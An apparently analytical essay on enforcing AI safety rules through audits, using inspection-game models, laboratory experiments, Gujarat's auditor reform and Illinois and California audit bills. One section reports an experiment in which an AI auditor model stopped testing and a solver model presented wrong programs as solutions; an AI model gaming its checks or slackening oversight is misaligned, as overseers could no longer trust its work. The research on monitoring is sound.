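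*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, which took part in the study, describes a sample of 960 highly polluting plants. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to receive extra inspections and left 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was sure to be inspected in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another inspection in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year. The regulator's staff carried out the extra inspections but could not choose which plants in the group received them.

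The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the inspections were poorly targeted, because the random ones had found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. They used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator picks plants. When the regulator made its own choices, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten inspections. In the model's simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

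If, as that figure suggests, a random inspection reduces pollution a third as much as a chosen one, making 10% of inspections random loses about 7% of the total reduction. The real loss is probably smaller, because a regulator would give up its least promising inspections first. This loss seems reasonable if it ensures that no firm can escape attention by keeping quiet. But the threefold difference comes from a simulation, and the experiment did not compare a regulator that had full discretion with one that had none.

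The Gujarat regulator achieved this even though, as Duflo and colleagues found, its information about pollution was poor. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further and improved every later choice of which plant to inspect.

Discretion over penalties can be valuable for similar reasons. Kang and Silveira studied the enforcement of water pollution rules in California, where regulators often punished similar violations differently. They estimate that most of this variation reflected differences in polluters' compliance costs rather than the preferences of individual regulators. Forcing regulators to ignore those differences would have raised the cost of enforcement and reduced compliance among the polluters whose violations did the most harm.

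How far these findings apply to AI depends on what the regulator knows. An inspector in Gujarat can learn from years of visits which plants are likely to be dirty. The AI Office has only just begun to enforce its rules, and much of what it knows about developers comes from the developers themselves. Its judgement about whom to audit is probably less reliable than the Gujarat inspectors', so it would lose less by choosing some audits at random.

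## Inspection when the regulator cannot commit to an audit rate

An audit programme that deters every developer finds no violations. After a few years, the finance ministry will ask why it is paying for the audits, and the regulator may decide to assign its staff to other work. It then audits less, developers notice, and some of them start breaking the rule, which gives the regulator a reason to audit again.

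The schemes in the previous section assumed that the regulator would keep to its audit rate. Without that commitment, the regulator and the developer play what economists call the *inspection game*. The developer decides whether to violate the rules and the regulator decides whether to audit, and neither knows what the other has chosen.

Suppose a developer gains 50 million from a violation. An audit always detects the violation, and the developer then pays a penalty of 200 million. Each audit costs the regulator 5 million, and catching a violator is worth 25 million to the regulator, counting the credit it earns and the problems it can have fixed. The table shows each side's payoff in millions.

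| | Regulator audits | Regulator doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer −150, regulator +20 | Developer +50, regulator 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −5 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If the regulator never audits, the developer violates. If the developer violates, the regulator does better by auditing. The developer then complies, and the regulator can save 5 million by not auditing. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random, each with a set probability.

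To find that outcome, let a be the audit rate and v the probability of a violation. Violating earns the developer 50 − 200a on average, and complying earns it nothing. It violates for certain if a is below 25% and complies for certain if a is above 25%, so it is willing to mix the two only at exactly 25%. An audit earns the regulator 25v − 5 on average, which is zero when v is 20%. In equilibrium, therefore, the regulator audits 25% of the time and the developer violates 20% of the time. In general, if c is the cost of an audit and R is what a catch is worth to the regulator,

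a = G/F and v = c/R.

The penalty F doesn't appear in the formula for violations. If the legislature doubles the penalty to 400 million, the audit rate halves to 12.5% and the developer still violates 20% of the time. Making compliance cheaper doesn't reduce violations either. If automation cut the gain from 50 million to 5 million, the regulator would audit only 2.5% of the time, and violations would stay at 20%.

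Violations fall only if auditing becomes more worthwhile for the regulator. Halving the cost of an audit cuts the violation rate from 20% to 10%. More accurate audits also reduce violations. If an audit detects a violation with probability d, the regulator audits at rate a = G/(dF) and the developer violates at rate v = c/(dR). If audits caught only half of violations, the regulator would audit 50% of the time and the developer would violate 40% of the time.

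If the regulator can bind itself to an audit rate of 26%, the developer loses 2 million on average by violating, so it always complies. The regulator spends 1.3 million a year on audits, compared with 1.25 million before. If each violation does 80 million of harm, the extra 50,000 a year prevents an expected harm of 16 million. But if the regulator is not bound to this rate, it could save the 1.3 million by cancelling the audits once the developer complies, and a developer that expects this will ignore the announced rate.

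### The paradox of penalties

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he accused economists such as Becker of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Alone on his island, Crusoe could plan for the weather, which didn't react to his plans. After he found a footprint, he had to plan for someone who might react. Tsebelis argued that Becker had treated the police like the weather by assuming that they would patrol just as often after higher penalties had reduced crime.

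Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries as well as speeding drivers, and concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the enforcers' incentives. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same result when players are unsure of each other's payoffs and when they have more than two options. As evidence, Tsebelis's 1989 article cited a review for the American National Academy of Sciences that had found no firm proof that penalties deter. This is weak support, because the review attributed the lack of proof to poor data.

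The claim drew many replies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in an article also called *Crime and Punishment*, judged that Tsebelis's main criticism of policy analysis still held despite them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the result the "paradox of penalties" and lists later work on repeated play, games with several players, and long-serving inspectors.

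A regulator that deals with the same developers every year can earn a reputation for carrying out the audits it announces. Skipping a year of audits saves it 1.3 million once, but if developers then stop believing its announcements, violations return to 20% and cause 16 million of expected harm every year. A regulator that cares about this harm and expects to be around for a while should therefore keep auditing. Reputation gives it this incentive only if developers can tell when it has stopped, which is hard for a developer to judge from its own audits alone. At an audit rate of 26%, a developer has a 22% chance of going five years without an audit even if the regulator keeps its word.

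Another objection, especially relevant to AI, is that Tsebelis assumes the regulator can audit as often as it likes. If the regulator has only enough staff for an audit rate of 20%, a penalty of 200 million is too low to deter the developer, which violates every time. Doubling the penalty lowers the audit rate needed to deter violations to 12.5%, which the staff can manage, and violations fall from 100% to 20%. Higher penalties therefore reduce violations when verification capacity is the limit, though without commitment they can't eliminate them.

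The paradox also depends on the regulator valuing every catch equally, whatever the size of the fine. If doubling the fine also doubled the value of a catch to the regulator, violations would fall from 20% to 10%.

Tsebelis considered police who choose their patrol rate first. He argued that if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, violations would stop and they would want to cut back. That is true, but a regulator required by statute to carry out its audits can't cut back.

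### What people do in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for testing the paradox. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. In each round, two participants could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could check on them. A theft gained the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft.

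The punishment was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 points in the other half. It rose midway through the first experiment and fell midway through the second. The observed figures in the table are ranges that cover the middle half of the rounds.

| Experiment and punishment | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 6 points | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
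| First, 25 points | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Second, 6 points | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Second, 25 points | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less often when the punishment rose, as Tsebelis predicted, but by much less than the theory implies. Theft also fell, contrary to the theory. Inspectors checked about a third of the time, so a thief facing the larger punishment lost about 4 points per theft on average, which gave people good reason to steal less.

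Rauhut and Junker attribute the difference to limited rationality. They simulated players who learned from experience, and the simulations best matched the real results when about half of each decision was random. Without randomness, theft and inspection matched the predicted averages but swung in large waves. By this account, higher penalties deter theft because inspectors are slow to inspect less in response. A regulator that is slow to cut its audits may therefore get some of the benefits of commitment by accident.

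Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, ran an inspection game between employers and workers. Theory predicts that fines for shirking reduce shirking and that bonuses for working increase it, because an employer that must pay a bonus to every worker it finds working has less reason to inspect. Fines did deter shirking. In *Bankers, beware*, a briefing on the experiment, Nosenzo and colleagues report that bonuses didn't make people work harder, and that joint earnings were 19% higher with fines. But their study of repeated play, *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game*, found that when employers could reward or punish workers whether or not they had inspected them, rewards were more effective.

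The newest experiment, *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), put 675 people in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for the Red Cross. A second chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, and higher probabilities cost more. Depending on the version, the second member, the third member or a computer drawing at random set the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points.

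Higher sanctions went with more detection when a person had set the sanction, the opposite of what the paradox predicts, but not when the computer had drawn it. However, these enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone, so the experiment tests their sense of duty more than Tsebelis's game. Also, very few groups chose the highest sanction.

The potential takers saw the sanction but not the detection probability. About a third expected more detection with higher sanctions, a third expected less, and the rest saw no clear relationship. Higher sanctions still reduced taking. Developers can't learn from a higher maximum fine how often to expect an audit, so the regulator has to tell them separately.

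### Auditing whether companies delete data

*Governing AI Forgetting* (February 2026) analyzes audits that check whether companies have removed people's data from trained models. Its game replaces the yes-or-no choices of the inspection game with choices of degree. The company decides how thoroughly to remove the data, knowing that thorough removal makes its model worse, and the auditor decides how many tests to run. If any test fails, the company pays a fine and has to remove the data properly.

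*Governing AI Forgetting* proves that the model has exactly one equilibrium, in which the auditor always runs some tests and the company never completely ignores deletion requests. Higher fines improve compliance in this model because the auditor counts them as income and so has more reason to test. In the simulations, most of the improvement came before the fine reached about twice the cost of a single test.

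The number of tests can also fall as deletion requests increase. The table shows solutions to the paper's equation, using the settings from its simulations and a fine equal to the cost of 20 tests.

| Share of training data to delete | Chance that one test detects a failure | Tests | Overall detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6.2 | 40% |
| 4.6% | 13% | 7.4 | 63% |
| 25% | 16% | 7.1 | 72% |

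When a company has more to delete, it does so less thoroughly, which makes failures easier to detect and lets the auditor run fewer tests. But the drop from 7.4 to 7.1 is too small to justify reorganising an audit programme. The paper suggests that this may help explain why China's 2025 rules call for less frequent data audits, but there are many other possible reasons. The simulations also use a very small model that recognises handwritten digits.

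If the auditor announces the number of tests in advance and commits to it, its payoff, which combines fine income, costs and compliance, is always higher than if it keeps the number secret. But an auditor that cares enough about income will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company will delete less.

The same thing can happen in the inspection game if the regulator cares only about catching violations. If it commits to an audit rate of 26%, it catches nobody and loses 1.3 million a year, but at 24% the developer violates every year and the regulator makes 4.8 million. Commitment protects the public only if the regulator cares about preventing harm or someone else chooses the rate.

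### A language model and its auditor

In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues applied the inspection game to training AI models. One model, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer. Another, the auditor, writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the program pass. Training rewards both models. A violation here is a wrong answer that the solver presents as a solution.

Their equilibrium matches the one above, except that auditing a good answer carries an extra cost. If that cost were 5 million in the earlier example, on top of the 5 million for the audit itself, the violation rate would rise from 20% to (5 + 5)/(25 + 5), or 33%. The size of the solver's penalty again affects only the audit rate.

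The experiments used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, and compared several ways of setting the rewards. In the fixed default scheme, the solver gained 1 point for a correct program and lost 1 if the auditor caught a bug. The auditor gained 1 for a catch and lost 1 for a false finding, but lost nothing by letting a faulty program pass. As the solver improved, the auditor tested fewer programs, and partway through training it was letting 99.7% of them pass without a test.

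| Training | Wrong answers, as a share of all attempts at held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| At the start | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

With the simple right-or-wrong rewards, the auditor stayed active, but the solver gave almost as many wrong answers as before. An algorithm that chose among eight sets of rewards after each round of training worked better. Some sets raised the solver's penalty for a caught bug to 1.8 points or lowered it to 0.4. Others raised the auditor's reward for a catch to 1.7 or penalised the auditor for missing bugs.

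No single set of rewards explains the improvement. The algorithm's final estimates of how well the eight sets worked ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the set with the lowest penalty for the solver scored highest. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the improvement to switching between sets, but they trained each version only once.

The solver improved partly by declining to answer more often. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, it gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% under the simple rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. It chose well when to decline, since 99% of its answers were wrong when the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it had declined.

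Agarwal and colleagues also propose a safeguard that they did not test in these experiments. A judge would review every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of those it passes, and neither model could know in advance which ones. If the auditor stopped looking, the judge would find problems in the answers it had passed.

### What holds a regulator to its audit rate

The simplest way to commit a regulator to an audit rate is to write the audits into law. Illinois requires an audit every year, whereas the AI Act leaves the decision to the AI Office. If the law instead sets a fixed timetable of one audit every four years, a developer can break the rule in the other three. The law can avoid this by fixing the rate but choosing the years at random, or by having auditors examine the records of every year since their last visit, though the second method works only for violations that leave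 a trace.

Where the law sets no schedule, the regulator can publish its sampling rule, draw the names in public and report how many audits it did. This makes a broken promise much easier to spot. At a promised annual audit rate of 26%, a single developer has about a 5% chance of going ten years without an audit. With ten developers and published figures, one year without any audits is as strong evidence of a broken promise as those ten years would be for a single developer.

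Money is the usual reason for cutting audits, so a ring-fenced budget, which the regulator can spend on nothing else, removes much of the temptation. If cancelling an audit no longer frees money for other work, the audit costs the regulator little. In the inspection game, lowering that cost from 5 million to 1 million reduces violations from 20% to 4% even without a binding promise. The budget has to last several years, or the legislature will cut it after the first year with no findings. It also shouldn't come from fines, because the regulator would then lose its income whenever deterrence worked. (Paying private auditors by results creates a similar difficulty.)

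Permanent staff lower the cost of each additional audit in much the same way, since the regulator pays their salaries whether they audit or not. Contracts with outside experts are easier to cancel. But managers can move permanent staff to other work, and at the AI Office the people who would evaluate models are also following up on incidents. A team that does only audits would be harder to divert.

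Any audit rate fixed in advance can turn out to be too low. If the gain from violation rises from 50 million to 60 million, or developers redesign their violations so that audits catch fewer of them, 26% is no longer enough. The law should therefore set a minimum rate that the regulator can exceed but not lower.

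## Private auditors and who pays them

A minimum audit rate set by law still requires people to do the audits. The EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety, and a moderately thorough audit of one developer takes months. Governments short of staff are turning to private firms because these firms can pay AI specialists the going rate and hire more of them as demand grows. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their voluntary work with such evaluators, though Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are many questions about the field's independence.

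Those questions arise because the developer usually picks and pays the auditor. Suppose an audit firm earns $150,000 a year in profit from one developer and hopes to keep it as a client for ten years. The firm can keep the client by overlooking a skipped test, but if it reports the omission, the developer may hire someone else, and the firm would lose up to $1.5 million.

The deterrence condition therefore applies to auditors too. The chance that somebody exposes a false report, multiplied by what the auditor then loses, must be at least $1.5 million. If nobody checks the auditors' work, that chance is close to zero. Then, even if the law guarantees an audit every year, the detection rate may be so low that the audits deter nobody.

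### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, whose pollution regulator has used private auditors since 1996. The auditors measured each plant's air and water pollution three times a year and sent the regulator a yearly report. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and could fire it after a year, according to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*

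In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. The old system stayed in place for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated the measurements for a random 20% of these audits. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

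Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie, a research funder that supported the study. IGC describes the new reports as statistically equal to the truth, meaning any remaining gap could be due to chance.

Plants also polluted less once they could no longer expect a favorable audit report. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* reports a reduction of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollutants, which the regulator considered a priority. If pollution follows a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The gain is modest, but the legal limits and the number of scheduled audits stayed the same.

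An 80% fall in false reports would make violations much easier to deter. Suppose auditors hired by AI developers let 75% of violations pass, and a similar reform cut that to 15%, raising the detection rate from 25% to 85%. With an audit every year, the penalty needed to deter a violation worth $50 million to the developer would fall from $200 million to about $59 million.

The reform's random assignment and fixed fee removed most of the reward for leniency, because a plant could no longer choose to rehire a lenient auditor. Its repeat measurements made false reports riskier. If 20% of audits are checked, the auditor with $1.5 million at stake would be deterred only by losing at least $7.5 million when caught, which is probably more than a small firm owns. Reducing the reward for leniency is therefore a better starting point than threatening auditors with fines.

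Because the researchers introduced most of these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Checking auditors' work by repeating their measurements would also be harder for AI. A second team can rerun a hacking test and compare scores, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's cybersecurity is "adequate", so a difference between their reports doesn't prove that either was lenient. Random assignment needs several qualified firms that do no other business with the developer, and there may be few.

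The results convinced Gujarat's regulator to change its rules. In 2015 it issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What an auditor earns when developers comply

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that one alternative, paying auditors for each violation they find, would fail. They model a *regulatory market*, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must buy the services of private regulators. They apply the same model to auditors in the version published in 2024.

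The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that pays the auditors but can't tell good ones from bad. Each auditor chooses to be thorough or superficial. In the main example, a thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a superficial one never does. Thorough auditing costs 1 unit more than the auditor can earn from its clients, whereas superficial auditing breaks even. (The units are arbitrary, so let one unit be $1 million.)

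Companies race each other in pairs, and each sees what kind of auditor it has before deciding whether to develop its AI safely. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

The government can pay auditors in two ways. A *bounty* is a payment for each unsafe company caught. A *vigilant incentive* is a payment to every auditor, which the government takes back if the auditor let an unsafe company through. The table shows what an auditor earns, in millions of dollars, when either payment is $1.2 million.

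| What companies do | Thorough auditor, bounty | Superficial auditor, bounty | Thorough auditor, vigilant incentive | Superficial auditor, vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never comply | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Comply only if the auditor is thorough | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it describes companies that audits can deter. These companies comply when the auditor is thorough, so the auditor earns no bounties for catching violators but still has to pay for its tools and specialists. The auditor is better off doing superficial audits, and the companies then stop complying.

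A bigger bounty doesn't solve this, because the better the auditor is at deterring violations, the less it earns. With a $3 million bounty, a thorough auditor earns $0.8 million on average while companies are breaking the rules. Once they comply, it loses $1 million, whatever the bounty.

With the vigilant incentive, the auditor keeps its payment when companies comply, so it is paid for deterring violations. When auditing the companies in the bottom row, it profits from being thorough whenever the incentive exceeds the extra cost of $1 million. Gujarat's bonus had a similar advantage because it rewarded accuracy, so an auditor could earn it by truthfully reporting that a plant complied.

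Even vigilant incentives don't keep every auditor thorough. If companies get used to complying whatever the auditor does, a superficial auditor earns $1.2 million and a thorough one only $0.2 million. Auditors then become less thorough, and some companies return to unsafe development, much as in the inspection game.

A more serious difficulty is that the government has to discover the violations its auditors miss, which requires skilled staff of its own. The model assumes it always discovers them. If it discovered only one in five, a superficial auditor would keep its payment 80% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed $5 million instead of $1 million. The government could instead leave the payment at $1.2 million and fine the auditor at least $3.8 million for each missed violation it discovered.

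The model also compares private auditors with a government that audits companies directly and is equally good at catching violations. The government deters more unsafe development, but it also slows companies down when the risk is low enough that society would prefer them to go faster. Private auditors tend to give up thorough auditing in those cases because it doesn't pay. Bova and colleagues count this as a large advantage under uncertainty. But they find that overregulation is no longer an important concern when a disaster would do enough harm to outsiders, so the advantage is smallest for catastrophic risks.

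These theoretical results come from simulated companies and auditors that copy whoever is earning more, and nobody has tried vigilant incentives on real AI auditors. Bova and colleagues also found that the benefits weaken when there are only ten AI companies, which is closer to the number of frontier developers. The argument against bounties depends less on the model's particular numbers, because it requires only that companies respond to good auditors and auditors respond to money. Bounties also tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate violations when there are few real ones, which would add to the false findings.

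### The Illinois audit mandate

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies the requirement to large developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53. According to the law firm Cooley, the requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies.

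The developer must hire an independent third party that has appropriate expertise and none of the conflicts of interest the Act specifies. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. It also assesses internal controls, identifies material deviations from the law, and recommends improvements where appropriate.

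The audit also covers unreleased models. The Act requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. An auditor could therefore look for failures that a limit on public users wouldn't prevent.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General enforces the Act, as in California and New York, so a critical audit could lead directly to a penalty. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. This helps deter violations, but it also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to the developer.

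Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform. The conflict rules can exclude a firm that owns shares in the developer, for example, but any auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. The "substantially complied" standard also lets an auditor make a generous judgement that nobody could prove dishonest. Publishing the reports helps a little, because an incident that contradicts one would embarrass the firm that wrote it.

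Illinois could adopt the Gujarat system without spending much public money. Large developers must already pay charges that help fund the Act's administration. If the state raised these charges, used the proceeds to pay auditors and assigned the auditors at random, developers would still bear the cost but would no longer choose who audits them. At $1 million per audit, auditing ten developers would cost $10 million a year, and repeating two of the audits would add $2 million.

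### Verifiers, insurers and public auditors

Several American proposals give the private sector a larger role by licensing *independent verification organisations*. The government sets the outcomes it wants, and the licensed bodies compete to certify that developers achieve them. House members introduced one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a developer in court without fully protecting it from liability.

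California has moved more slowly. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed SB 53's audits, which would have begun in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 establishes how verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CIO Dive reports that such audits are voluntary for companies.

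Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that the verifiers understand the technology better than any agency and that competition will make them keep improving their methods. Legislators would otherwise have to write detailed rules for systems that change faster than the law. But developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, so verifiers may compete to be lenient.

Suppose Connecticut's pilot had five verifiers that catch 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30% of violations. If the state assigned them at random, the average detection rate would be 58%. If developers could choose their own verifier, one that planned to break a rule would hire the verifier that catches 30%. Licensing can raise the standard of the worst verifier, but the developers with the most to hide will still look for whichever verifier is worst.

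*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a way to keep private auditors without this problem. Companies now select the outside firms that assess them, so the paper calls for a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Central funding resembles the Gujarat pool, but the clearinghouse would also need to prevent developers from choosing among the evaluators it accredits.

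AI Frontiers favors compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that accepts a dangerous developer at a low premium may have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to judge the risk correctly and to keep checking after it signs the contract. An ordinary auditor paid by the developer has less reason to be careful.

But this discipline works best for losses that happen often enough to show which insurers are careless. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, an insurer that ignores the risk has an 82% chance of collecting premiums for 20 years without paying a claim. If the disaster happens, the insurer can lose no more than its assets or the policy limit. Insurance would therefore do more to prevent moderate harms than to prevent the catastrophes that frontier safety laws mainly target.

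The remaining option is for public officials to do the most sensitive audits themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine audit regimes to work out who should audit which parts of advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could examine governance and security and run the tests that need only query access.

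The case for public auditors is strongest where an audit reveals secrets that could be dangerous, such as model weights or working instructions for a weapon. Public auditors also don't have to worry about losing clients. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of staff, far more than the AI Office has working on safety. Governments turned to private auditors because they had too few public ones.

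A regulator with few staff could catch more violations by checking the work of private auditors than by doing all the audits itself. Suppose it can examine two of ten developers a year, and an honest audit catches half of the violations at the developer it examines. Working alone, the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting a given violation. If private auditors examine all ten developers and the regulator repeats two of those audits at random, the chance is at least 50%, as long as the private auditors stay honest. The penalty needed to deter a violation that would gain a developer $50 million then falls from $500 million to $100 million.

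### California's proposal for auditors inside developers

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Instead of letting large frontier developers choose their own auditors, the bill would have the state assign "embedded evaluators" to them. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes these evaluators as third-party auditors, so the bill would combine private expertise with public selection.

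Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would revise SB 53 and cover more companies. It defines a large developer as one that spends over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This test would cover a well-funded start-up that sells little, which SB 53's revenue test can miss. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

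Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. They would have 24 hours to report critical safety incidents, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports.

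An evaluator who works inside a company could hear about a skipped test within days, whereas a yearly auditor might see only the paperwork that staff prepared afterwards. Continuous access would also make it harder for staff to hide problems before a visit. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding outside auditors, but a developer that selects its auditors voluntarily can replace them.

Evaluators assigned by the state still might not be independent. Those who spend years with the same engineers may come to share their view of which risks matter, or hope to work for the company later. Gujarat assigned a new auditor at random every year, which limits such attachments, but an evaluator who leaves after a year takes away much of what they learned about a complicated company. Longer postings with occasional checks by a second team might be a reasonable compromise.

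AB 1 is still a bill. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sponsors it, and Mowshowitz strongly endorses it, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. According to Newsweek, the draft federal Great American AI Act would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements.

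## Hiding violations, redesigning them and reporting them

Most auditors see much less than an embedded evaluator would, and a developer that breaks a rule can spend money to hide even more from them. Higher penalties will therefore lead some developers to comply and others to put more effort into hiding violations. A developer can also wait until the regulator finds a violation, then change its conduct just enough that the regulator has to find it again.

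### How larger fines encourage concealment

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, adds concealment to Becker's model of fines by letting offenders spend money to reduce their chance of being fined. He finds that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one.

Suppose audits catch 25% of violations when a developer hides nothing. If the developer spends x million on concealment, the detection probability falls to 25% / (1 + x/10), so spending 10 million halves it and spending 20 million cuts it to a third. The developer chooses x to minimise its concealment spending plus the expected fine. The table shows the result, in millions.

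| Fine | Spending on concealment | Detection probability | Expected fine | Total cost of violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 12.5% | 20 | 30 |
| 360 | 20 | 8.3% | 30 | 50 |
| 640 | 30 | 6.3% | 40 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 5% | 50 | 90 |

Quadrupling the fine from 160 million to 640 million leads developers to hide violations more, which halves the detection probability, so the expected fine only doubles. Deterring a violation worth 50 million to the developer takes a fine of 360 million, compared with 200 million if developers couldn't hide anything.

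Larger fines still deter more developers in this example, but they also lead those that break the rule anyway to spend more on hiding it. A developer that would gain 100 million from a violation, before paying for concealment, breaks the rule at every fine in the table. Raising the fine from 160 million to 1 billion only makes it spend another 30 million on concealment. Unlike the fine, that spending is a loss to society. At a fine of 1.21 billion, the developer complies and stops spending on concealment. The most wasteful fines are therefore those large enough to be worth hiding from but too small to deter. Malik finds that concealment costs also give the authority a reason to screen offenders when deterring all of them isn't worthwhile.

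Making concealment harder can deter violations as effectively as a much larger fine. If halving the detection probability cost 20 million instead of 10 million, a fine of 245 million would deter the violation worth 50 million. Records that nobody can alter unnoticed make concealment harder in this way.

It is hard to know how much companies spend on concealment. Heyes (1994) cites "extensive anecdotal evidence" that firms in the United States and elsewhere had made their operations harder for environmental inspectors to assess. Advance notice probably makes concealment easier. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the best fine is the maximum when inspections are a surprise, but may be lower when the regulator announces them. A thorough audit of a frontier developer takes months and needs the company's cooperation, so it can hardly be a surprise, although auditors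 can still choose at short notice which records to read.

### Redesigning a violation after the regulator finds it

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies firms that respond to a penalty by changing the violation. The regulator commits to a detection technology, then the firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and penalises the conduct, the firm can either stop or pay to redesign it. If the firm redesigns it, the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch.

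Because penalties have an upper limit, the model has three possible equilibria. In *full compliance*, the firm never does the harmful thing. In *harm until recognition*, it does harm until the regulator recognises the conduct, then stops. In *persistent redesign*, it pays the penalty, changes the conduct and continues to do harm.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why a developer might redesign a violation once it is caught. Suppose a violation earns the developer 10 million a month, the maximum penalty is 30 million and a redesign costs 20 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance of recognising the violation each month, each version lasts ten months on average and earns 100 million, or 70 million after the penalty. That is more than the cost of a redesign, so the developer redesigns the violation and continues.

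| Monthly chance of recognition | Profit from one version, after the penalty | What the developer does | Penalties imposed | Duration of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 million | Keeps redesigning | 0.6 a year | Permanent |
| 15% | 37 million | Keeps redesigning | 1.8 a year | Permanent |
| 25% | 10 million | Stops when caught | One in total | Four months on average |
| 40% | −5 million | Complies | None | None |

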